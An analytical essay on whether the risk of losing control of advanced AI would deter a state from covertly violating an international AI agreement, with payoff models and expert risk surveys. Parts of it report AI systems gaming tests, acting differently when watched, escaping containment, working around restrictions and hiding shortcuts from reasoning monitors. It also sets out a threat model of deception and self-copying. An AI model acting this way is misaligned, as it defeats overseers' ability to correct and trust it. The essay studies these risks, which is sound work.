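# Does the risk of losing control deter a state from racing in secret to build advanced AI?

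## Why a state might secretly break an AI agreement, and why the danger might stop it

Since about 2023, researchers have proposed that states agree to hold back the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. They mainly fear that people could not control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They also worry about war, misuse and mass unemployment. Such an agreement would set a capability limit, the level of AI development that the parties promise not to exceed.

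An AI system's capability is hard to measure, so most proposals limit the inputs to it, mainly the computing power used in training. One of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to forbid a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored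 sites (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025).

The draft also bans some research, because a limit on computation alone would allow more capable AI over time. Better algorithms and data have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a limit on computation alone and accepts that AI would keep improving under it. No states have signed either kind of agreement, and Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for theirs did not yet exist.

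### The temptation

A party that wants to be free of an agreement can leave it openly. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. The period is meant to be short enough for the parties to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that has started building one. But a party that gives any notice also warns the others that it will soon be free of the capability limit. A state might instead start a covert project, developing AI beyond the limit and hiding it from the other parties, so that they stay within the limit in the meantime.

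In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study how tamper-resistant chips could help police an agreement and describe several ways to evade it. A government could report a batch of chips lost in transit and send them to a secret data center. It could also stockpile chips that lack the monitoring hardware, or manufacture new ones in secret.

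A state that cheats hopes to win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes the phrase "complete world domination". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how AI might bring this about. Superintelligence would speed up every kind of military innovation at once. It might locate an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A state with those abilities would no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation, the threat that now keeps the great powers from attacking one another.

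A government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage will be tempted to break an agreement secretly, whether or not that expectation is sound. AI may never provide such an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one or two steps ahead would be enough, and they point out that a rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's model.

The usual penalties look small compared with such a prize. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. Sanctions also come only after a violation, and a cheater that succeeds has little to fear from countries it can now coerce. Sanctions can therefore hurt it only between the day the others discover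 the project and the day it reaches its goal. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If penalties are this weak, it matters a great deal whether the danger of the technology could help deter violations.

### The danger

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behavior line by line. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the system so that it scores better on some measure. The measure is a stand-in for what the developers want, and a system can score well on it without doing what they want.

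Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty programs and rewards it whenever a program passes its tests. The model can earn the reward by repairing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass, which is often easier. Both methods earn the same reward, so training may well reinforce the cheating. Scher and colleagues report that current models do exploit unintended solutions like this, despite their developers' best efforts.

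A developer who notices can protect the tests and train again. A system that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons is harder to deal with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that training rewards what a system does and reveals little about why it does it. Many goals can produce the same good behavior during training and very different behavior afterward. Testing may not expose the difference, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior in response.

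An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. In a weak system, misalignment is a nuisance, since people can retrain the system or switch it off. Loss of control means that the developers can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. Misalignment could lead to loss of control because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A capable misaligned system would therefore have an incentive to deceive its developers, or to copy itself onto other computers before they could stop it. Even if the system were not hostile, people could die because it was using resources they needed.

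### The argument for restraint

Could this danger hold back a state that penalties would not? The case that it could rests on four premises, and a reader can test each of them separately:

1. Haste and concealment raise the risk that a project will lose control of its AI.
2. Loss of control would harm the state that cheated, along with everyone else.
3. The leaders of that state know this.
4. The danger therefore shrinks the expected prize enough to change their decision.

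Katzke and Futerman give the fullest version of the argument that the danger might deter a state. They grant race advocates' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the system could overwhelm any army, including that of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. The same premise makes loss of control more likely. A lead can be decisive only if it opens so fast that rivals have no time to catch up or intervene, and progress at that speed leaves little time to develop methods of control. They infer that an informed and rational state would build superintelligence only if it believed that another state was doing so.

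That inference assumes that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence, an assumption Katzke and Futerman openly say they do not argue for. It also relies on three dangers: loss of control, war between great powers, and the concentration of domestic power in the hands of whoever runs the system. Their conclusion could therefore be correct even if loss of control alone would not restrain any state.

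Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think haste is dangerous. They write that building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that a race would draw time and resources away from safety research. A race would also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. They are much less confident that governments will see the danger. They think policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

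Their subject, however, is an open race between the United States and China, in which each side fears the other will finish first. A covert project's rival is keeping the agreement, so the project has to hurry for a different reason, which is to finish before anyone discovers it. That deadline could be tighter or looser than the one a competitor sets, so evidence about open races does not show how large the effect of haste would be in a covert project.

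*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives as one motive for cheating that the benefits of more capable AI go to the developers while the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity. This explains why a government might take more risk than the world would want, since it can disregard the harm to foreigners. The motive is still consistent with the premise that loss of control harms the cheater too, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would also kill the government's own people.

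Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the danger is real but doubt it would be enough to deter states. They consider a process in which AI systems take over AI research entirely, with each generation designing the next. They write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start this process at full throttle. They still expect states to be tempted. In the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the view that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. By contrast, they note that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

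The passage is a warning about how officials might think, and it contains no evidence that any government thinks this way. The objection that leaders would not stop is still serious, because it applies even if the danger is real and they know it threatens their own state.

Whether the danger deters a state depends on what its leaders believe they are choosing between. "Better dead than Red" expresses a preference for catastrophe over defeat. But if the leaders believe their rival is keeping the agreement, the alternative to cheating is the present balance of power, which most governments would much rather have than defeat. The slogan is therefore a better description of a state that suspects its rival of cheating than of one that trusts its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect states to trust each other in this way, and rely on the threat of sabotage by rivals to keep each state's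 projects in check.

### Making cheating worth less, and making it worth too little

If a state's leaders see some risk of losing control and would mind the result, that risk almost by definition lowers the value of cheating. But the risk changes what the state does only if it makes cheating less valuable than complying.

The danger of losing control can make racing less attractive without deterring a state from it, as payoff tables in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate. In the table that represents the view of racing's advocates, a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if it shares in mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the 4 to a 3, because they argue that a decisive advantage is harder to achieve than the advocates suppose, partly because very fast progress would make it harder for anyone to stay in control. This leaves the state indifferent between racing alone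 and mutual restraint. The numbers only rank the outcomes and don't measure how much better one is than another.

Aarne and Petrie model covert violation directly, by comparing the expected value of cheating with the value of keeping the agreement. If a state values the present balance of power at 1, dominance at 2 and a catastrophe at 0, and feels sure of winning, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe reduces the value of cheating from 2 to 1.8. That is still much higher than the value of complying, which is 1. The risk would have to pass 50 percent before this state did better by complying. The threshold would be lower for a state that doubted it would win or valued dominance less.

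The value of complying can also change with what a state expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders on the verge of building superintelligence who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The leaders also see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America holds back, which they consider just as bad. The model predicts that they will build despite taking the danger seriously, because restraint looks riskier. If they were confident that China would hold back too, the same 10 percent risk could stop them. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it.

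Judging the argument takes four steps. The first is to work out how high the risk of losing control must be before complying is better for a government than cheating, given what it thinks it could win and lose. The second is to estimate the actual risk, both for a hurried project in general and for one that is also hidden. There is little direct evidence on hidden projects. Scher and colleagues think it likely that no large secret state-run AI facility existed when they wrote, so much of the evidence on secrecy and safety has to come from older weapons programs. The third step is to consider what leaders believe, because they respond to the risk they perceive, and they may trust their own system more than they would trust a rival's. The fourth is to ask whether fear of the technology would keep two such governments within the limit when neither can be sure the other is complying.

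## Calculating what a secret project is worth to the state that runs it

A covert project can end in four ways. The other parties may discover it and stop it. It may fail without being discovered. It may succeed and give the state control of a system that provides a decisive advantage. Or it may reach its goal, but the state then loses control of the system. Whether leaders think such a project is worth starting depends on how likely they consider each outcome and how much they would gain or lose from it.

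The following calculation is an original illustration, simpler than the published models that come up later. It sets the value of complying with the agreement at 0 and the value of a controlled win at 1, so every other gain or loss is a multiple of the prize. Five quantities go into it:

- d is the chance that the other parties discover the project in time to stop it.
- K is the penalty that discovery brings. A K of 0.2 means a loss one-fifth the size of the prize.
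- s is the chance that a project reaches its goal if nobody discovers it.
- r is the loss-of-control risk, the probability that a project which reaches its goal loses control of the system.
- L is the harm ratio: how bad the state thinks loss of control is, in multiples of the value of the prize.

Discovery costs the state K and happens with probability d, so it contributes −dK. The project stays hidden and reaches its goal with probability (1 − d)s. In that case the state gains 1 if it keeps control, which has probability 1 − r, and loses L if it does not. A hidden project that fails leaves the state where it started and adds nothing. (The calculation ignores the cost of running the project, which would make cheating somewhat less attractive.) Adding these up gives:

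Value of cheating = −dK + (1 − d)s[(1 − r) − rL]

A state that cares only about this total cheats if it is above 0 and complies if it is below. The break-even risk is the value of r at which the total is exactly 0. The part in square brackets equals 1 − r(1 + L), because losing control costs the state both the prize it would have had and the harm on top. Solving for r gives:

Break-even risk = [1 − dK / ((1 − d)s)] / (1 + L)

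The penalty appears only in the numerator and the harm ratio only in the denominator. If discovery brought no penalty, the numerator would be 1 and the break-even risk would be 1/(1 + L), whatever the chances of discovery and success. Poor odds would then make a project less valuable, though not worse than complying, because the state loses nothing by failing. But if dK is larger than (1 − d)s, the state complies even when the technology is perfectly safe.

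### A worked example

Suppose the other parties have a 50 percent chance of discovering the project, an undetected project has a 50 percent chance of reaching its goal, and the penalty is 0.2. The expected penalty is then 0.1, and the chance of reaching the goal undetected is 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.4, so the penalty cancels 40 percent of the prize and leaves 0.6 in the numerator.

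| Harm ratio (L) | Break-even risk, penalty of 0.2 | Break-even risk, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% |

The first row describes leaders for whom losing control would mean only missing out on the prize. A 10 percent risk lowers their expected prize from 0.25 to 0.225, so the project's value after the expected penalty falls from 0.15 to 0.125. Hardly any leader would abandon a project over that difference. With a harm ratio of 10, the same risk makes the project worth −0.125, and the state complies.

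A 10 or 20 percent risk of losing control of advanced AI deters a state only if its leaders regard that loss as a disaster several times larger than the prize. People often argue for restraint by saying that the risk makes the prize worth less than it seems, but a reduction of 10 or 20 percent leaves most of the temptation in place.

With better detection, a smaller risk of losing control would be enough to deter a state. If the chance of discovery in the example rises from 50 to 70 percent, the break-even risk for a state with a harm ratio of 1 falls from 30 percent to about 3 percent. If the chance of discovery is above roughly 71 percent, the penalty alone deters the state.

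### What published models imply

Aarne and Petrie assign complying a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. A state that values dominance at 2 can therefore gain 1 or lose 1, so its harm ratio is 1. They consider 1.5 a more reasonable value for dominance, which reduces the possible gain to 0.5 and raises the harm ratio to 2.

They valued dominance at 1.5 times a state's present position, as a compromise between two views of what states want. If a state values territory and other resources in proportion to how much it has, dominance might be worth between 2 and 10 times its present position, and its harm ratio would be between about 0.1 and 1. If a state mostly wants to keep what it has, dominance is worth barely more than its present position, and the harm ratio is very high. A contented state can therefore have a high harm ratio without an unusual fear of extinction, because it would gain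 so little from dominance compared with what it could lose.

Combining the value of 1.5 with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, Aarne and Petrie find that a state complies as long as it puts its chance of winning after a violation below 74 percent. The danger does little of the work here. With no chance of catastrophe at all, the figure would still be 67 percent. Most of the restraint comes from the fear of losing the race that follows, since the model counts defeat as just as bad as catastrophe. They call that assumption unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and they note that correcting it could make cheating more tempting. (They also give 1 divided by the value of dominance as the risk above which a state complies however sure it is of winning. Their own inequality implies 1 minus that fraction, or 33 percent when dominance is worth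 1.5.)

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, either of which might secretly resume development. A country gets 1 point for surviving and up to 4 more for strategic control, of which it gets 2 while both sides comply. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it complies and 20 percent if it secretly advances. After accounting for these risks and development costs, complying is worth 2.5 points, and a secret advance is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond. A 20 percent chance of catastrophe is therefore too low to deter a country that expects to stay hidden. The chance would have to reach 34 percent. These numbers imply a harm ratio of about 1.9.

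If the rival detects the cheating in time, it resumes its own program, and the cheating country ends up in an open race worth only 1.0. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to make complying as good as cheating. If a secret advance were no more dangerous than complying, Gan's formula would require a 44 percent chance. The danger does not deter the country by itself, but it lowers the chance of detection that inspectors have to achieve.

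Gan's example also suggests that a penalty of 0.2 may be too small. Finke expects only minor material consequences for a great power that breaks an agreement, but a state that cheats also loses the agreement. In Gan's numbers, that loss is equivalent to a penalty K of about 0.9. With a penalty that large, the state in the worked example would comply even with no risk of losing control.

### When the rival may get there first

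In the worked example, complying has a value of 0, which is right only if the rival also complies. A state that suspects its rival of running a secret project has to compare cheating with a future in which the rival might win.

Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders in this position, who face a 10 percent risk of losing control if they build and a 20 percent chance that China builds if they do not. These leaders are on the verge of success, so the calculation leaves out the chances of discovery and failure. They also count a Chinese superintelligence as a loss of L, so on the scale used here building is worth 0.9 − 0.1L and holding back is worth −0.2L.

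Building is worth more than holding back at every value of L. If L is 10, building is worth −0.1 and holding back is worth −2. These leaders build even though they expect to end up worse off than today. Raising L increases building's advantage, the opposite of its effect when the rival complies. Fear of catastrophe restrains a state only if the state believes it can avoid the catastrophe by holding back.

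If q is the chance that the rival builds when this state does not, the break-even risk in this simple case becomes (1 + qL)/(1 + L). As L grows, it approaches q but never falls below it. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of its rival building superintelligence if it does not will therefore accept any risk under 20 percent, however terrible it thinks loss of control would be. The effect remains when the project might be discovered or fail. In the worked example with a harm ratio of 10, the break-even risk rises from 5.5 percent to about 24 percent if the rival has a 20 percent chance of building whenever the state's own project does not succeed.

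The same choice arises in Gan's model once a country has caught its rival advancing. It can wait, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, or resume its own program and raise the chance to 40 percent. It resumes because an open race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. Private developers reason this way too. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, who has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" but has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

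*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much a rival's behavior matters when a state decides whether to pause or race. In its two-state model, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. When the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. The formulas then imply that a state prefers to pause only if the harm is more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win when its rival pauses, or about 8.9 times when its rival races.

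Roussel and colleagues measure those costs relative to defeat, so they must be converted to harm ratios, which are measured relative to compliance. When both states pause, each still has an even chance of winning safely later, so pausing together is worth half a win. Relative to that baseline, the lower threshold corresponds to a harm ratio of about 4.2.

Katzke and Futerman's example assumes that the rival's chance of building stays fixed at 20 percent, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to doubt this. A state that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, while one that holds back makes the opponent less likely to race. A secret project avoids provoking the opponent only until it is discovered. Suppose again that the harm ratio is 10. If discovery would raise the rival's chance of building from 20 percent to just 33 percent, cheating in the worked example is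 no better than complying, even with a perfectly safe system. A state that fears its rival's success therefore has a strong reason not to provoke it, if it thinks discovery is likely.

The example also treats Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. Suppose instead that the leaders distinguish between the two and expect a Chinese project to carry the same 10 percent risk as their own. Holding back then means a 2 percent chance that China loses control and an 18 percent chance that it dominates. Building means a 10 percent chance that America loses control. Leaders who want only to avoid these outcomes, and place no value on American dominance, would hold back if they thought Chinese dominance was less than about 44 percent as bad as loss of control.

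### What determines the harm ratio

An early model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman has a parameter for this ranking, called enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a competitor with an enmity of 0.4 regards another's victory as 40 percent as bad as disaster. At an enmity of 1, it considers the two equally bad. In the modified example, purely defensive leaders would narrowly hold back at an enmity of 0.4 but would build at 1.

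Governments have good reason to treat extinction as much worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to all humans is also a threat to national survival. The harm ratio is therefore large for a government that cares about its nation's survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance. A conquered country still has living citizens and might regain its independence.

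Katzke and Futerman accept Sears's observation but not the conclusion that states must give priority to threats to humanity. In the theory of international relations they use, a state also treats being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, and it may think defeat more likely than a catastrophe for humanity. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that governments might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis.

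People's statements about acceptable risk imply very different harm ratios. With no penalty and a rival that complies, Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb corresponds to a harm ratio of about 330,000. Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about officials who would tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more. Such officials must either have a harm ratio of 9 or less, or believe that holding back means defeat and that defeat is nearly as bad as extinction. The fact that a catastrophe could kill everyone is therefore not enough to predict how a given government will weigh it.

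Leaders may also care more about their own position than about the nation's. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments consist of many people with their own aims, and that a party trying to stay in power may act against the country's long-term interest. A ruler who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, if nothing changes has less to lose from a gamble. He may also have more to gain if he is among the few who would acquire the domestic power that Katzke and Futerman warn about, and this larger gain would lower his harm ratio further. Officials outside that circle might fear the project even if it stayed under control.

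The harm ratio expresses harm as a multiple of the prize, so it also rises when leaders expect less from winning. To support their doubts about a decisive advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that progress in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. If the state in the worked example has a harm ratio of 1 and then halves its estimate of the prize, while the penalty and the disaster remain as bad as before, both K and L double. The break-even risk then falls from 30 percent to about 7 percent. Persuading a government that it would win less could therefore restrain it as effectively as persuading it that the danger is much greater.

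### Which numbers are guesses

All five inputs are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to most of them. Nobody has a record of covert AI projects from which to estimate the chances of discovery or success. The size of the penalty depends on whether it is sanctions or the rival's return to the race. Gan says that "no evidence guides" the values his model assigns to survival and control, and those values determine the harm ratio. The formula also holds r fixed, although a state could lower r by spending more time on safety.

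Modelers disagree widely about r. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for development at full speed and 25 percent as a cautious lower case, and cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. In the worked example, with a rival that complies, a 75 percent risk would deter even leaders who cared only about the prize. A 25 percent risk would deter only leaders with a harm ratio above 1.4, and a 5 percent risk only those with a ratio above 11.

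## Estimating the risk of losing control of a hurried project

The loss-of-control risk r applies to a project that has already built a system strong enough to give one state a decisive advantage. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no record of how often developers lose control of one. An analyst has to infer r from what experts expect, how today's systems misbehave, and theories about how stronger systems would differ.

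### What experts expect

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group of respondents estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others estimated the probability of that outcome within 100 years, or the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it.

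| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about control is the closest to r, but its answers are hard to reconcile with the others. They put the risk higher than the answers about extinction from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers also varied widely. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk at 10 percent or more, and a minority gave very high figures, which pulled the means far above the medians.

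Other wordings might have changed the answers much more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He thought many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organizers point out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every participant answered two questions about such outcomes and that each version produced a median of 5 or 10 percent, so one odd wording doesn't explain the result. But only 15 percent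 of the invited researchers took part, and others who share Dietterich's view may also have declined. Who answers can matter a great deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and remains an assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 5 and 10 percent.

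The rapid scenario is more relevant, since a covert project that reached its goal would have built AI at least as capable as the AI in that scenario. However, the question measures deaths rather than loss of control, so it includes a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI but leaves out a takeover in which most people survive but are powerless.

The figures in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, look far more alarming but are of little use for estimating r. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe. They also expected some of the worst harm to come from dangerous capabilities, which MIT Sloan says could do harm through misuse as well as misalignment.

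Some prominent researchers are much more worried than the median survey respondent. Scher and colleagues report that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent in 2023, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

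In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading. Some very well-informed people therefore think the risk is large, but such statements don't show how common that view is, because researchers who speak publicly about the danger are probably more worried than their colleagues.

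AI systems' own answers are not an independent check, because the systems learned from human writing, which includes years of argument about this question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 question, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure r. The respondents estimated the chance that a catastrophe will ever happen, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose an expert thinks only superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and sees a 50 percent chance that someone builds it and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. That expert must put the risk at 20 percent if superintelligence is built.

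A second correction lowers the figure, because the surveys cover every project in the world and r concerns only one. If ten equally risky and independent projects carry a combined risk of 20 percent, each carries about 2 percent. But respondents presumably had ordinary AI companies in mind, and a state trying to finish before inspectors find its project might take more risk than those companies would. The surveys do not show how large any of these corrections should be.

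### What current systems do

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions the breach as a new element in the safety debate. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. Rendall and colleagues cite this investigation and OpenAI's own technical report as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. If that is right, the incident resembles the model that rewrites its tests instead of repairing the program, although in this case the model also broke into another organization's computers.

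Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam and did no harm, but Fortune reported that the police objected to Anthropic taking two months to detect the action and tell them. Such a delay would matter much more with a system that could use the time to copy itself or hide what it had done.

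*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a different problem at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The drop in visible cheating was therefore a poor guide to how much cheating remained, and a developer in a hurry could easily have taken it for success.

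*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and reports that all seven have appeared in experiments or in systems already in use. It also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 4, incidents are widespread and do measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control fail and attempts to correct the system do not work. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fell short of level 5 because people discovered them and could still change or restrict the systems.

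Because of that difference, the incidents support a higher estimate of r but don't supply a number. A project loses control only if its system is seriously misaligned and its developers fail to notice and correct it in time. Today's failures are evidence mainly about misalignment. If a hurried project had a 50 percent chance of producing a seriously misaligned system, r would be 5 percent if developers failed to correct such systems one time in ten, and 40 percent if they failed eight times in ten. Their success with current models is weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, since a system able to defeat armies would also be far better at evading its developers.

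Counting incidents would not solve this problem. A rate of one misbehavior per million tasks would be reassuring only if the misbehavior were random. A misaligned system that understood its situation might behave well until it had an opportunity to take control, and then it would need to misbehave only once.

### Whether the prize and the danger go together

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, because gaining that advantage requires progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Progress might become that fast if AI took over the work of improving AI. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on a system many times more capable. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

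If they are right, leaders who use an average figure for the risk will overvalue the project. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that progress will be explosive. Explosive progress would carry a 40 percent risk of losing control, but success would bring a decisive advantage. Slower progress would carry a 5 percent risk and bring no such advantage. The average risk is 22.5 percent, but the government can gain the advantage only if progress is explosive, when the risk is 40 percent. Discounting the advantage by the average risk would overstate its expected value by almost 30 percent.

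According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But on a related question, the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching that point.

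The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers some support for the idea that speed is dangerous. Its median estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. But AI also becomes far more capable in the rapid scenario, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

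Katzke and Futerman's argument has a more specific weakness when applied to a covert project. They acknowledge that a state could also gain a decisive advantage gradually, by staying ahead for long enough, but consider this unlikely because rivals would see it coming and intervene, and because gradual improvements tend to spread across borders. A covert project's rivals, however, do not know about it, and they are holding back their own development to comply with the agreement. A state that stayed hidden for several years might therefore build a decisive lead without explosive progress, and it could use some of that time to develop ways to control its AI.

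So a decisive advantage implies less about the danger of a covert project than about the danger of an open race. Going slower also increases the risk of discovery, because each additional year gives the other parties more time to find the project. A state that fears discovery may hurry anyway, even leaving aside how secrecy itself might affect safety.

### Reasons to expect a lower risk

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is only a placeholder for a definition. If analysts may imagine any ability that physics allows, they can imagine any threat, and no policy could protect against all of them. He suggests thinking about limits instead. For example, even a very advanced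 AI could not foresee the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private, because the AI would lack the detailed information needed to predict the toss.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger. This is a fair answer to anyone who is reassured by the vagueness of the concept, but it gives no reason to think the risk is high.

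Fearon's main argument is about the value of winning more than the danger. He thinks AI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, partly because a weaker country could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities if missiles no longer worked. If so, winning is worth less and the harm ratio rises. But he says he has no "considered views" on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency. Nuclear deterrence may offer little protection against such a system, which has no cities to lose. Doubts about whether superintelligence is near don't lower r either, but they do lower s, the chance that the project reaches its goal.

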